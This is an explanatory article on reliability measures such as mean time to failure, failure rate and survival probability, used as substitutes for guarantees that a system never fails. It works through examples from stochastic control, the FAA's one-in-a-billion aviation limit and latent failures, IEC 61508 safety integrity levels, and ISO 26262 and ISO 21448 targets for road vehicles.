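# Mean time to failure and failure rates as substitutes for probability-one safety

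## The quantities that replace zero risk

Mean time to failure, failure rate and survival probability describe how long a system is likely to work before it first fails. They come from reliability engineering. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a chapter of the statistics handbook published by NIST, the US standards agency, traces the field's methods to nineteenth-century insurance companies, which used them to work out profitable premiums. Engineers now use the same numbers to set safety targets for aircraft, industrial plant and road vehicles. Control theorists, who design the rules a machine uses to correct its own behaviour, use them to measure how well those rules keep a robot or vehicle out of danger.

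Mean time to failure and failure rates replace a stronger guarantee, that the system will never fail. For many systems, nobody can give that guarantee, because disturbances such as wind, sensor noise and uneven ground act on a machine for as long as it runs, and one may eventually be too large to correct. Engineers can still state how likely the system is to fail within a given time.

### A system that is certain to fail

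Cosner, Culbertson and Ames (2024), in *Bounding Stochastic Safety*, give a very small example. The state of the system is a single number, x. At each step a controller picks an input u, and the next state is that input plus random noise d:

x(k+1) = u(k) + d(k)

At each step, the noise is a new draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The system is safe while x lies between −1 and 1. The controller can choose any input, and its best choice is always 0, which centres the distribution on the safe interval. Even then, the noise carries the state out of the interval with probability 0.317 at every step.

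The chance of surviving k steps is therefore 0.683^k, which is 15% after five steps, 2% after ten and about one in 2,000 after twenty. This chance shrinks towards zero, so failure is certain in the long run even though the controller is the best possible. The mean time to failure is 1/0.317, or about 3.2 steps.

More generally, systems exposed to unbounded disturbances leave a bounded set with probability 1 over an infinite horizon, as *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2023) notes. This happens because each step has at least some fixed chance p > 0 of failure, so the chance of surviving k steps is at most (1−p)^k, which approaches zero as k grows. Reducing the noise lowers p, but not to zero. With half the standard deviation, the example fails with probability 4.6% per step, and its mean time to failure is 22 steps.

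A guarantee for all time is possible only if the disturbances have a maximum size, a condition that *Synthesis of safety certificates for discrete-time uncertain systems via convex optimization* (2025) states explicitly. The maximum must also be small enough. In the example, an input of 0 would keep the system safe forever if the noise never exceeded 0.9, but noise spread evenly between −1.2 and 1.2 would still cause failure at one step in six.

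Real disturbances have physical limits, so a designer can assume a worst case and plan for it. Cosner and colleagues object that this makes machines too cautious, because it guards against worst-case sequences of disturbances that rarely occur. The guarantee also fails if a disturbance exceeds the assumed limit. They instead work from the probabilities of disturbances of different sizes and accept some probability of failure instead of a guarantee.

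### Exit time, survival, failure rate and mean

The *safe set* contains the states in which a system counts as safe. In the example it is the interval from −1 to 1. For a walking robot it might be every posture in which the robot has not fallen. The system fails when it leaves this set, so the choice of boundary determines what counts as a failure in the quantities below.

The *exit time*, T, is the random time at which the system first leaves the safe set. T has no cap here, although some control papers impose one. *Strong Duality and Dual Ascent Approach to Continuous-Time Chance-Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025), for instance, fixes a final time and treats a run that is still safe then as ending at that moment, so the average exit time can't exceed the cap.

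The *survival probability*, S(t) = P(T > t), is the probability that no failure has happened by time t. Reliability engineers also call it the reliability function. Its complement, 1 − S(t), is the probability of failing by time t, which Cosner and colleagues call the K-step exit probability when measured over K discrete time steps.

The *failure rate*, or hazard rate, is the probability of failing per unit of time, given that no failure has happened yet. In the one-step example, the probability that a new run fails exactly at its tenth step is only 1%, because few runs get that far. The failure rate at the tenth step is still 32%, because it is calculated only over runs that reach that step.

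Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines the failure rate λ(t) in continuous time as the probability that a system working at time t fails within the next interval, divided by the interval's length, in the limit as that length shrinks to zero. NIST compares the rate to a speedometer reading, which gives the speed at one instant and may change at the next. Because the rate is measured per unit of time, it is not a probability and can exceed 1. For example, a part that fails at a constant rate and lasts half an hour on average has a failure rate of 2 per hour. Multiplying the rate by a short enough interval gives approximately the probability that a working system fails within that interval.

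The *mean time to failure*, MTTF, is the average of T. It also equals the area under the survival curve:

MTTF = ∫ S(t) dt, from t = 0 to infinity

This is because a lifetime is the sum of all the moments at which the system is still working, so the average lifetime is the sum, over all moments, of the probability of still working at that moment. For the one-step example, the sum is 1 + 0.683 + 0.466 + 0.318 + ... = 3.15, the same figure as before. The similar-sounding mean time between failures (MTBF) applies only to equipment that returns to service after repair, according to Electropedia's *mean operating time between failures* (2015).

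### When the rate is constant

The formulas become very simple if the failure rate is a constant, λ. To survive until just after time t, a system must first survive until t and then get through one more short interval Δt, which it does with probability 1 − λΔt. So

S(t + Δt) ≈ S(t) × (1 − λΔt)

As Δt shrinks, this becomes the differential equation dS/dt = −λS. A new system is working at time 0, so S(0) = 1, and the solution is

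S(t) = exp(−λt)

The area under this curve is 1/λ, so MTTF = 1/λ. When the rate varies, the survival probability is exp(−H(t)), where H(t) is the total rate accumulated up to time t (IEEE, *Hazard Function*). Eventual failure is certain if H(t) grows without limit.

If the failure rate is constant, a unit that has run for ten years is as likely to fail in the next year as a new one. This assumption suits failures with outside causes, such as cosmic ray hits, but not bearings that wear. NIST's *Exponential* recommends the constant-rate model for the long middle part of a product's life, after early defects have appeared and before wear sets in. Many controlled systems also approach a constant failure rate once the influence of their starting state has faded.

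The table converts between the usual ways of stating a constant rate, for a system that runs all 8,760 hours of a year.

| Failure rate per hour | MTTF | Probability of failure within one year |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ (one in a thousand) | 42 days | 99.98% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 years | 58% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 11 years | 8.4% |
| 10⁻⁶ (one in a million) | 114 years | 0.87% |
| 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 years | 0.088% |
| 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) | 114,000 years | 0.00088% |

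In the lower rows, the probability is almost exactly the rate times the number of hours. In the upper rows, multiplying this way overestimates the probability. At 10⁻⁴ per hour it gives 88% instead of 58%, because it includes risk for systems that have already failed. Aviation authorities use the rate in the last row as their limit for catastrophic failures.

*Risk, Failure Probability, and Failure Rate* (Adams, 2017), a short guide from NASA's Kennedy Space Center, uses the example of a "100-year floodplain", which has a flood rate of one per hundred years. The probability of at least one flood in ten years is 9.5%. The same calculation gives 63% for a century, so more than a third of such centuries would pass without a flood.

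### Three misreadings of the mean

At a constant failure rate λ, only 37% of systems last as long as their MTTF, since S(1/λ) = exp(−1) = 0.37. Half have failed by the median lifetime, which is 0.693/λ, or about 69% of the mean. The mean is higher than the median because a few very long lives pull it up.

A second mistake is to read the MTTF as a lifespan. An MTTF of a billion hours means that if a million units run for a thousand hours each, one will fail on average. It does not mean that any unit will run for 114,000 years, and it does not describe what happens to the units as they age.

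Hard disks are the best-documented case. *Disk failures in the real world* (Schroeder and Gibson, 2007) examined replacement records for about 100,000 disks. The manufacturers' datasheets gave MTTFs of 1 to 1.5 million hours, or 114 to 171 years, for products with a nominal life of five years. Those MTTFs correspond to 0.58% to 0.88% of disks failing each year, but customers commonly replaced 2% to 4% a year. The replacement rate also rose steadily with age, whereas a constant-rate model assumes it stays flat.

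Part of that gap comes from the definition of failure. Customers replace disks that their own tests mark as faulty, and one manufacturer found nothing wrong with 43% of the disks it got back. The ageing is harder to explain this way. More recently, the cloud storage company Backblaze (2026) reported that 1.36% of its more than 344,000 drives failed in 2025. That rate corresponds to a mean time to failure of about 74 years, which still doesn't predict how long one drive will last.

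Seagate's *Hard disk drive reliability and MTBF / AFR* explains that the company estimated mean time between failures (MTBF), in hours, by running large numbers of drives for a few weeks or months and extrapolating. Seagate has since replaced MTBF with the annualized failure rate (AFR), a percentage. Its product manual describes both measures as population statistics that are "not relevant to individual units".

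A system with an infinite MTTF can still fail, and the third misreading is to assume that it never will. Suppose the probability of surviving to time t is S(t) = 1/(1+t), with t in hours. Half of these systems fail within the first hour, 90% within nine hours and 99% within ninety-nine. Every one of them fails eventually, because S(t) falls to zero. The MTTF is the total area under S(t), which is infinite because the area up to time t is ln(1+t), and this grows without limit.

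This can happen because the failure rate, 1/(1+t), keeps falling, so a tiny minority of units last long enough to make the average infinite. The system would meet a requirement that the MTTF be at least a million hours, although half of the units would fail within an hour. An experimenter who watched for 1,000 hours, and counted the units still working as having lasted 1,000, would record an average life of 6.9 hours.

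### An average, a rate and a probability over a period

A safety claim may give a mean time to failure (MTTF), a failure rate, or a probability of failure over a stated period. If the failure rate is constant, any one of them determines the other two, so people often treat them as interchangeable. Electropedia's *mean operating time to failure* (2015) gives the MTTF of unrepaired items as the reciprocal of the failure rate, provided the rate is constant.

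Assuming a constant failure rate can give wrong predictions, as an example in NIST's handbook shows. A company makes fuel pumps whose failure rate rises with age, and a typical car uses its pump for 800 hours a year. The handbook's formula gives an MTTF of about 7,200 hours, or nine years of driving. About 3% of the pumps fail in the first year and 30% within five years. An engineer who knew only the mean and assumed a constant rate would predict 10% and 43%.

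A mean time to failure doesn't show how failures are spread over time. Even at a constant failure rate, one system in twenty fails within the first 5% of the mean time, and one in twenty lasts more than three times the mean. *First Passage Value* (Saglam and Byl, 2018) studies systems such as walking robots, which can run for a long time but must eventually fall. It illustrates the spread with a coin that has a 1% chance of landing heads. The wait for two heads in a row averages about 10,099 tosses, and the standard deviation is almost the same.

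An average can also understate an improvement. MathPages' *Failure Rates, MTBFs, and All That* considers a device with two identical parts that fails only when both have failed. If the parts fail independently and at a constant rate, adding the second part raises the MTTF by only half. But during a mission that lasts 1% of one part's MTTF, it cuts the probability of failure by a factor of about 100, from about 1% to about 0.01%.

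A failure rate does not account for exposure. At one failure per million hours, a machine running for one day has about a 0.0024% chance of failing, while 10,000 machines running all year would have about 88 failures. The unit has to suit the part. Adams separates parts that fail with use, such as tyres, from parts that either work or fail on demand, such as the solenoid that starts an engine. An hourly rate is the wrong measure for the solenoid. A single rate also hides any change with age, such as the one in the disk records.

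A probability over a stated period comes closest to what a person exposed to the risk wants to know. ReliaSoft, which sells reliability software, recommends it over mean time to failure as the main measure, ideally with a confidence level. Adams's definition of reliability requires stating the environmental conditions as well as the mission time. A device with a 1% chance of failing in a year at 20°C may be much more likely to fail at 50°C.

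The probability of failure within a fixed period doesn't determine the risk after that period. Suppose two devices each have a 1% chance of failing in their first year. If the first has a constant failure rate, its chance of failing within ten years is 9.6%. If the second depends on a sealed battery that runs flat after fourteen months, its chance is 100%.

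## Aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight hour

Aviation authorities allow a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour for each way an aircraft's systems could cause a catastrophe. The figure dates from the certification of the supersonic airliner Concorde in the 1960s. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives its history in an appendix to *System Design and Analysis* (2024), Advisory Circular 25.1309-1B. The circular describes one acceptable way, but not the only one, for manufacturers to show that a large aircraft meets the safety regulation for equipment and systems.

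### From one in a million to one in a billion

Britain's aviation authority started from an estimate that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours. It attributed roughly 10% of them to the design of aircraft systems, which gave a limit for all systems together:

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁷ per flight hour

The Concorde standard applied this limit to all catastrophic failure conditions combined. A *failure condition* is an effect on the aircraft or on people, whatever faults produce it. Losing all pitch control, for example, is one failure condition, even if a dozen combinations of broken parts could cause it.

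To check the sum, engineers had to analyse every hazard and add up the probabilities, which the authority came to regard as onerous and somewhat impractical. It therefore assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each an equal share:

10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The FAA adopted the same approach in the first version of its circular, in 1982, and has kept the values since. All three inputs were rough. An aircraft with 300 catastrophic failure conditions could meet the limit for each and still reach three times the original total.

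A fleet of 5,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, flies 15 million hours a year in total. In that fleet, a failure condition exactly at the limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour would occur 0.015 times a year on average, or once in 67 years. The chance of at least one occurrence in thirty years of service is 36%. With 100 such conditions, the total rate would be 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, or an average of 1.5 catastrophes a year. At the accident rate from which the British authority started, the fleet would have 15 severe accidents a year from all causes.

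The FAA states that its values are not accident-rate goals or expectations, and airline passengers would be unlikely to accept 1.5 catastrophes a year as a target. The FAA keeps the values because aircraft designed under the whole body of guidance have had an acceptable safety record. That record supports the limit only in combination with the accompanying design rules.

### Severity and allowed probability

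The more severe the effect of a failure condition, the less often it may happen, so the limit for catastrophes is the strictest.

| Severity | Typical effects | How often it may happen | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | Probable: at least once in the life of each aircraft | 10⁻³ |
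| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possible injuries | Remote: unlikely on any one aircraft, but several times across a number of them | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, a crew too overloaded to rely on, serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Extremely remote: a few times in the life of all aircraft of the type | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable: not expected in the life of all aircraft of the type | 10⁻⁹ |

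The regulation contains only the words. The FAA supplies the numbers as guidance for manufacturers who calculate probabilities, and it doesn't ask for a calculation for minor conditions. The numbers also don't always match the words. In the fleet above, a single condition at 10⁻⁹ would probably never occur in thirty years, which fits "not expected", but a hundred such conditions would produce about 45 catastrophes.

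Each limit includes the phrase "on the order of" because data on component failures are rarely precise enough to compare exactly. For a remote condition, the FAA accepts a result up to twice the limit. For the two rarer classes, it accepts up to three times the limit, so a calculated probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour can still count as extremely improbable. It may allow larger factors in individual cases.

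The boundary between hazardous and catastrophic failure conditions is a matter of judgement. When the FAA revised the regulation, Canada's aviation authority argued that any death should make a failure condition catastrophic. According to *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the final rule that accompanies the circular, the FAA declined because the change would have departed from long-standing practice and from European guidance. A failure that kills one passenger can therefore count as hazardous, and its probability limit is then 100 times higher than the limit for a failure that kills two.

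### An average over flights

The limits apply to the *average probability per flight hour*. In principle, this is the number of times the failure condition will occur in the life of all aircraft of a type, divided by the total hours they will fly. In practice, engineers usually calculate the probability for a flight of average length and divide by that length.

If a part fails at a constant rate λ and mechanics check it before every flight, its probability of failure during a flight of length τ is about λτ, so its average probability of failure per flight hour is about λ. In other cases, this average can differ greatly from the failure rate at any given moment, and it can hide differences between flights.

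Suppose two systems each have an average failure probability of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, the limit for a hazardous failure, on an aircraft whose flights average five hours. System A fails at a constant rate. System B has two independent parts, both working at take-off, and fails only if both fail during the same flight. Each part fails about once in 7,000 hours.

| Length of flight | System A: failures per ten million flights | System B: failures per ten million flights |
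|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 | 0.2 |
| 5 hours | 5 | 5 |
| 10 hours | 10 | 20 |

System B is five times safer than system A on short flights but twice as dangerous on long ones, because the probability that both of its parts fail grows with the square of the flight's length.

Basing the calculation on a flight of average length can also give the wrong average failure rate. If half the flights last one hour and half last nine, the mean is still five hours, but system B fails 8.2 times per ten million flights instead of five. Its true average failure rate is therefore 64% higher than the calculated one. The FAA requires a better model when the difference is likely to be significant. One of its examples is a fluid leak that becomes critical only on flights longer than the average.

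Some failures matter only in one phase of flight, such as landing. Dividing the probability of such a failure by the length of the whole flight would make it look rarer on long-range aircraft, although each flight has only one landing. The FAA therefore tells manufacturers to calculate the probability per flight and divide by one hour, regardless of the flight's length. A landing failure with a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁹ per flight counts as 5 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, even on a five-hour flight, where dividing by the full length would give 10⁻⁹.

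MathPages' *Probability for Regulatory Requirements* argues that failures concentrated in one phase of flight don't need different treatment. In its account, regulators divide by flight length to control deaths per passenger mile, so that one limit can serve both short-range and long-range aircraft. Large airliners all cruise at about 500 miles per hour, so hours are a good substitute for miles, and it makes no difference when in the flight the danger arises. This argument is sound if the aim is to compare aircraft by distance travelled. The FAA's method instead limits the risk of each landing, which is closer to what matters to someone boarding a particular flight.

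The gap between this average and a failure rate is widest for a *latent failure*, one that stays undetected until a check or a second failure reveals it. It counts on every flight until it is repaired. If mechanics check a part with failure rate λ every T hours, the average probability that it has failed is about λT/2. For a part that fails once in a million hours and is checked every 1,000 hours, that is 0.05%. Dividing by a flight length of five hours gives 10⁻⁴ per flight hour, 100 times the failure rate.

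MathPages' *Changes in Appendix F of AC 25.1309-1B* shows why the failure rate alone is a poor measure of the risk from latent failures. Suppose a latent failure that leaves an aircraft one step from catastrophe occurs seven times in the life of a fleet. The fleet makes 70 flights in that state if checks are ten flights apart, and 70,000 if they are 10,000 flights apart. The failure rate is the same either way, but the risk is 1,000 times greater with the longer interval.

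The same article identifies a mistake in the FAA's published method. According to the circular's text, engineers should add up the probabilities for all flights in a period and divide by the number of flights, N. But the printed formula for latent failures divides the probability for one unspecified flight by N, so nobody can calculate the average from it. The FAA's 2022 draft and the European guidance contain a formula that works, and MathPages suggests that manufacturers propose using it until the FAA corrects the circular.

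### No single failure may be catastrophic

A calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ does not by itself show that a design complies. For example, the FAA describes a failure condition that meets the number even though relevant experience indicates that it can occur. The number supplements an older approach called fail-safe design, in which engineers assume that things will break and design the aircraft to survive.

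Under this approach, designers must assume that any single part or connection will fail during any flight, however unlikely, and ensure that the failure would not be catastrophic. If the failure of a single valve could bring down an aircraft, the design is unacceptable even if the valve's calculated failure rate is 10⁻¹² per hour, a thousand times lower than the numerical limit.

The rule makes sense because testing cannot confirm so low a failure rate for one part, so a claim that the part achieves it would rest almost entirely on assumptions. Two independent parts don't each need so low a rate. If each has a probability of 10⁻⁵ of failing during a one-hour flight, the probability that both fail is 10⁻¹⁰. This calculation holds only if the failures are independent, so the FAA treats any set of failures that a manufacturer can't show to be independent as a single failure.

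The limit has a few exceptions. Separate regulations cover some dangers, such as fragments from a burst engine rotor. The FAA also lets manufacturers disregard a failure so implausible that any experienced person would conclude it won't happen, but they can't use a probability calculation to reach that conclusion.

The explicit rule against catastrophic single failures was accidentally dropped from the general regulation in 1970. Manufacturers continued to follow it, and the FAA restored it in 2024. For a related regulation on how system failures affect the loads on an aircraft's structure, Airbus, Bombardier and the Canadian authority wanted to exclude single failures that a manufacturer had shown to be extremely improbable, while Boeing supported including them regardless of probability. The FAA included them, partly for consistency with its other rules and partly because it had determined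 that excluding them would reduce safety.

### Latent failures and check intervals

An average of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour can include a few flights with a much higher risk. Suppose a catastrophe requires both a latent failure, which is present on one flight in 1,000 without anyone on board knowing, and an active failure with a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour. The average probability of catastrophe is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, but on the flights with the latent failure it is 10⁻⁶.

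Since 2024, US regulations have placed extra conditions on any catastrophe that needs only two failures, if either could stay latent for more than one flight. The manufacturer must first show that it is impractical to design the combination out. The FAA cites the loss of Lauda Air Flight 004, which a combination of this kind in the thrust reverser system caused. It later ordered a third lock for the system, so that a catastrophe would need three failures instead of two. If a two-failure combination has to remain, the design must pass three numerical tests:

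- The average probability of the catastrophe must be on the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less.
- The probability that the latent failure is present must be at most 1/1000. Engineers calculate it by multiplying the failure rate by the exposure time, which is the longest time the failure can go undetected.
- Once the latent failure is present, the active failures that would complete the catastrophe must have a combined probability on the order of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour or less.

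A design can't be at the limits of both the second and third tests and still pass the first, because 1/1000 multiplied by 10⁻⁵ is 10⁻⁸, ten times the first test's limit. If the latent failure has a probability of 1/1000, the rate of active failures must be at most 10⁻⁶ per hour. If that rate is 10⁻⁵ per hour, the latent failure's probability must be at most 1/10,000.

An FAA example assumes flights of 2.5 hours. In one combination of failures, the latent failure has a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, and mechanics check for it every 1,000 hours. The active failure has a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour.

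Latent failure: 4 × 10⁻⁶ × 1,000 = 4 × 10⁻³

Active failure: 10⁻⁷ × 2.5 = 2.5 × 10⁻⁷

Both together: 4 × 10⁻³ × 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ = 10⁻⁹ per flight

Dividing by 2.5 hours gives 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour, which is below the limit of 10⁻⁹ for a catastrophe. The design still does not comply, because the latent failure has a probability of four in 1,000 and the regulation allows only one in 1,000. Checking for the latent failure every 250 hours would make the design comply without any change to the parts.

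Another part of the example fails for the opposite reason. The latent failure has a one in 100,000 chance of being present, because its exposure time is only ten hours. But once it is present, either of two active failures would cause the catastrophe, and their rates add up to 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, three times the limit for this remaining risk.

The FAA's example has seven combinations of failures, whose probabilities add up to about 2.2 × 10⁻⁹ per flight, or 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The whole system would pass on this average alone, but three of its five combinations of one latent and one active failure break one of the other two limits.

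For latent failures outside these two-failure catastrophes, the limit of 1/1000 is guidance, not law. The FAA had proposed to make it law for every latent failure that could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic condition. Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, objected that the limit would then apply even if three or four further failures had to follow before such a condition occurred. The FAA moved the general limit into the circular.

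Wherever practical, the FAA wants equipment that alerts the crew to a failure, so that the failure isn't latent. Periodic checks are the second choice. When the safety case depends on a check that isn't part of routine servicing, the check can become a *certification maintenance requirement*, a scheduled task that operators must carry out. The FAA illustrates the importance of these tasks with Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which crashed off California in January 2000, killing all 88 people on board. A critical part of the jackscrew assembly, which adjusts the aircraft's horizontal stabiliser, had worn out because it was given too little lubrication.

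More frequent checks aren't always safer, because mechanics who take apart a complex system between flights may introduce a new fault. The FAA therefore accepts that checks for some latent failures are better left to a maintenance facility, even if the exposure then exceeds its 1/1000 guideline. It also lets manufacturers start with cautious check intervals for a new system and extend them as service data accumulate.

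### Software and crew errors

The FAA intends its numbers only for hazards that are "statistically controllable". Engineers can estimate how often relays and pumps wear out or break from data on many similar units. Software doesn't wear out, and a mistake in its specification or code causes the same failure whenever the triggering circumstances recur, on every aircraft that runs it.

Engineers can find such mistakes in simple systems by exhaustive testing. For complex or closely connected systems, they may be unable to identify every state the system could enter, or may need an impractical number of tests. In that case, the FAA accepts *development assurance*, a planned process for finding and correcting mistakes in requirements, design and implementation. Developers write down all the requirements, including those that arise from interactions between systems, and establish that they are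 complete and correct. They then verify that the design meets them and that a fault in one place can't spread.

The worse the possible effect of a malfunction, the more rigorous this process must be. For software, the FAA accepts DO-178, a standard published by RTCA. Compliance shows that developers worked with a certain degree of care, but it doesn't produce a failure rate. A calculated 10⁻⁹ for a computer-controlled system therefore doesn't include an estimate of the probability of a software mistake.

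The FAA treats human error similarly, because it sees no feasible way to put a probability on mistakes by pilots or mechanics. Manufacturers must instead verify, with pilots and human-factors specialists, that the crew will recognise a warning and can respond in time without an excessive workload. If so, the safety analysis may assume that the crew responds correctly every time.

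## Failure-rate targets in industrial control and road vehicles

Industrial and automotive standards also set numerical limits, but on narrower events than the loss of an aircraft. IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic safety systems, limits how often a *safety function* may fail. A safety function is an action that keeps equipment out of danger, such as opening a valve when tank pressure gets too high. A related standard, IEC 61511, covers process industries such as oil, gas and chemicals.

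### Two measures for a safety function

An emergency valve may go unused for years before a *demand*, an event that requires it to operate. If the valve jams in the meantime, the failure can stay latent (unnoticed), so the important quantity is the probability that the valve has already failed when a demand occurs. IEC 61508 therefore uses the *average probability of failure on demand* (PFD) for functions with at most one demand a year.

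Railway signals operate continuously, and a failure can lead directly to an accident. For functions in continuous use, or with more than one demand a year, IEC 61508 uses the *average frequency of dangerous failure per hour* (PFH). *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) gives the PFH limits for the four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest.

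| Level | Probability of failure on demand (PFD) | Dangerous failures per hour (PFH) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

For rare demands, the rate of hazardous events is the PFD multiplied by the demand rate. A function at the upper PFD limit of SIL 1 fails on one demand in ten, so one demand a year leads to a hazardous event every ten years on average. The two columns match when there is one demand every 10,000 hours (a little over a year), because 10⁻¹ divided by 10,000 hours is 10⁻⁵ per hour.

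For frequent demands, this multiplication overstates the danger. The first demand after a failure causes a hazardous event and reveals the fault. If someone then repairs it, later demands do no further harm, so hazardous events can't outnumber failures. Analog Devices' *Why 'Hazardous Event Rate' Matters* gives a formula that covers both rare and frequent demands:

hazardous event rate = PFH × (1 − exp(−D × T/2))

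D is the demand rate and T is the time between tests. The part in brackets is roughly the fraction of failures that are followed by a demand before a test finds them. The function in the table fails dangerously once in a million hours and is tested once a year, so the formula gives a PFD of 0.44%.

| Demands per year | Hazardous events per 1,000 years: PFD × demand rate | Hazardous events per 1,000 years: formula |
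|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 44 | 8.7 |
| 100 | 438 | 8.8 |

With a hundred demands a year, a PFH of 10⁻⁶ per hour alone gives the right answer, 8.8 failures per 1,000 years. At one demand a year, where IEC 61508 switches from one measure to the other, multiplying the PFD by the demand rate gives a result 27% too high, and the PFH is two and a half times the correct value. *Demand rate and risk reduction for safety instrumented systems* (Hokstad, 2014) calls the distinction "somewhat arbitrary".

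IEC 61511 permits either measure for functions with more than one demand a year but gives no guidance on how to choose. Lundteigen and colleagues show the consequences for a flare system, which burns off gas that a plant needs to release. When the pressure in a drum gets too high, an electronic function opens a valve. If that fails, a mechanical device should open at a slightly higher pressure. The outlet must not fail to open more than once in 10,000 years. The figures imply that the mechanical device fails one time in a hundred, so the electronic function can be allowed to fail to respond up to once a century.

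If a safety function may fail on demand once a century, two demands a year require a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.005, which is SIL 2. Twenty demands a year require a PFD of 0.0005, which is SIL 3. The same target expressed as a frequency of dangerous failure per hour (PFH) is 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, which is SIL 1 regardless of the demand rate.

The higher SIL isn't necessarily harder to meet. In the example, the sensor, logic unit and valve together fail dangerously 4.1 times per million hours. With two demands a year, they meet the PFD requirement if the plant tests them every 2,439 hours, or 3.6 times a year. Their dangerous failure rate is nearly four times the PFH limit, and more frequent tests wouldn't lower it. The combined formula supports the PFD result, because tests would find about three-quarters of the failures before a demand.

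With twenty demands a year, the same parts would need 36 tests a year. Testing that often is difficult and wears out the equipment, so Lundteigen and colleagues propose also counting successful responses to real demands as tests.

### Hardware failures in road vehicles

ISO 26262, the main standard for electronic safety in road vehicles, assigns each hazard an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D. The level depends on how severe the harm could be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where it could happen, and whether the driver could prevent it. A car steering itself hard out of its lane without warning is an ASIL D hazard, because the driver can't correct it even with both hands on the wheel.

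The limits on random hardware failures are in FIT (failures in time), where 1 FIT is one failure per billion hours. Texas Instruments' *Types of Faults and Quantitative Random Hardware Failure Metrics* (2020) lists limits of 10 FIT for ASIL D and 100 FIT for ASILs B and C. The strictest limit is therefore 10⁻⁸ per hour, ten times the aviation limit for one catastrophic failure condition.

The limit applies to each *safety goal*, a top-level requirement such as preventing unintended full braking. All the hardware that could violate the goal counts toward the limit. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives the example of an electronic control unit that accounts for 3 FIT, which leaves 7 FIT for the other components.

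According to Kleyner and Knoell's *Calculating Probability Metric for Random Hardware Failures (PMHF)* (2018), the 2018 edition of ISO 26262 promotes using the average hourly probability of failure over the vehicle's operational lifetime. Engineers calculate the probability of failure within that lifetime and divide it by the number of hours. At 10 FIT (10 failures per billion hours), a car that runs for 10,000 hours has a one in 10,000 chance of violating a safety goal.

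The risk can rise over time even when this average stays within the limit. Suppose a function fails only when two independent parts have both failed, each part has a failure rate of 1,000 FIT, and nobody checks or repairs them. Over 10,000 hours, each part has a 1% chance of failing, so the chance that both fail is about one in 10,000. The function's average failure rate is then 10 FIT, which meets the strictest limit. But its failure rate starts at zero and reaches about 20 FIT by the end, so the risk in the oldest cars is twice the average.

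### Mistakes and limits of performance

Texas Instruments notes that the hardware calculations in ISO 26262 and IEC 61508 exclude systematic failures, such as a design mistake in a chip. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) explains that engineers have no broadly accepted statistical method for showing how reliable software is, so stricter safety levels require more rigorous development, as in aviation.

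Some methods do include an estimate for systematic failures, such as the one in the Norwegian handbook *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues, 2009). The handbook warns that calculations can produce extremely good but unrealistic figures, and that even its own results are for comparing designs and are not true values.

The hardware limit also leaves out accidents in which nothing has broken and the software runs as its designers intended. For example, a camera in perfect condition may fail to detect a pedestrian in low sun. ISO 26262 assumes that the intended behaviour is safe. Werling and colleagues point out that if the specification doesn't mention potholes, driving into one at full speed doesn't count as a malfunction.

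ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers these limits of performance. It requires developers to set an *acceptance criterion*, which defines how much risk is reasonable, and a *validation target*, a value they use to argue the vehicle meets the criterion. It doesn't set one number for all vehicles. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) lists several justifications the standard accepts, such as showing that a system prevents more harm than it causes, or that it is at least as safe as an established one. Developers derive the number from the benchmark they choose.

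ISO 21448 gives the example of automatic emergency braking, which can cause a rear-end collision if it brakes for no reason. Unintended braking must be no more frequent than the rear-end collisions that human drivers cause. If the vehicles in a country drive 500 billion kilometres a year and have 100,000 such collisions, the system may brake by mistake at most once every five million kilometres.

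This comparison is strict in that most unintended braking doesn't lead to a collision. Betschinske and colleagues note that it is also lenient, because emergency braking can't prevent every rear-end collision, so the benchmark overstates the benefit.

ISO 21448 gives little guidance on turning a limit for the whole vehicle into limits for its parts. According to *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), the standard uses the term "performance targets" for those parts but doesn't define it. The same paper finds that earlier work on such targets hasn't examined whether a part that meets its target in one condition also meets it in another.

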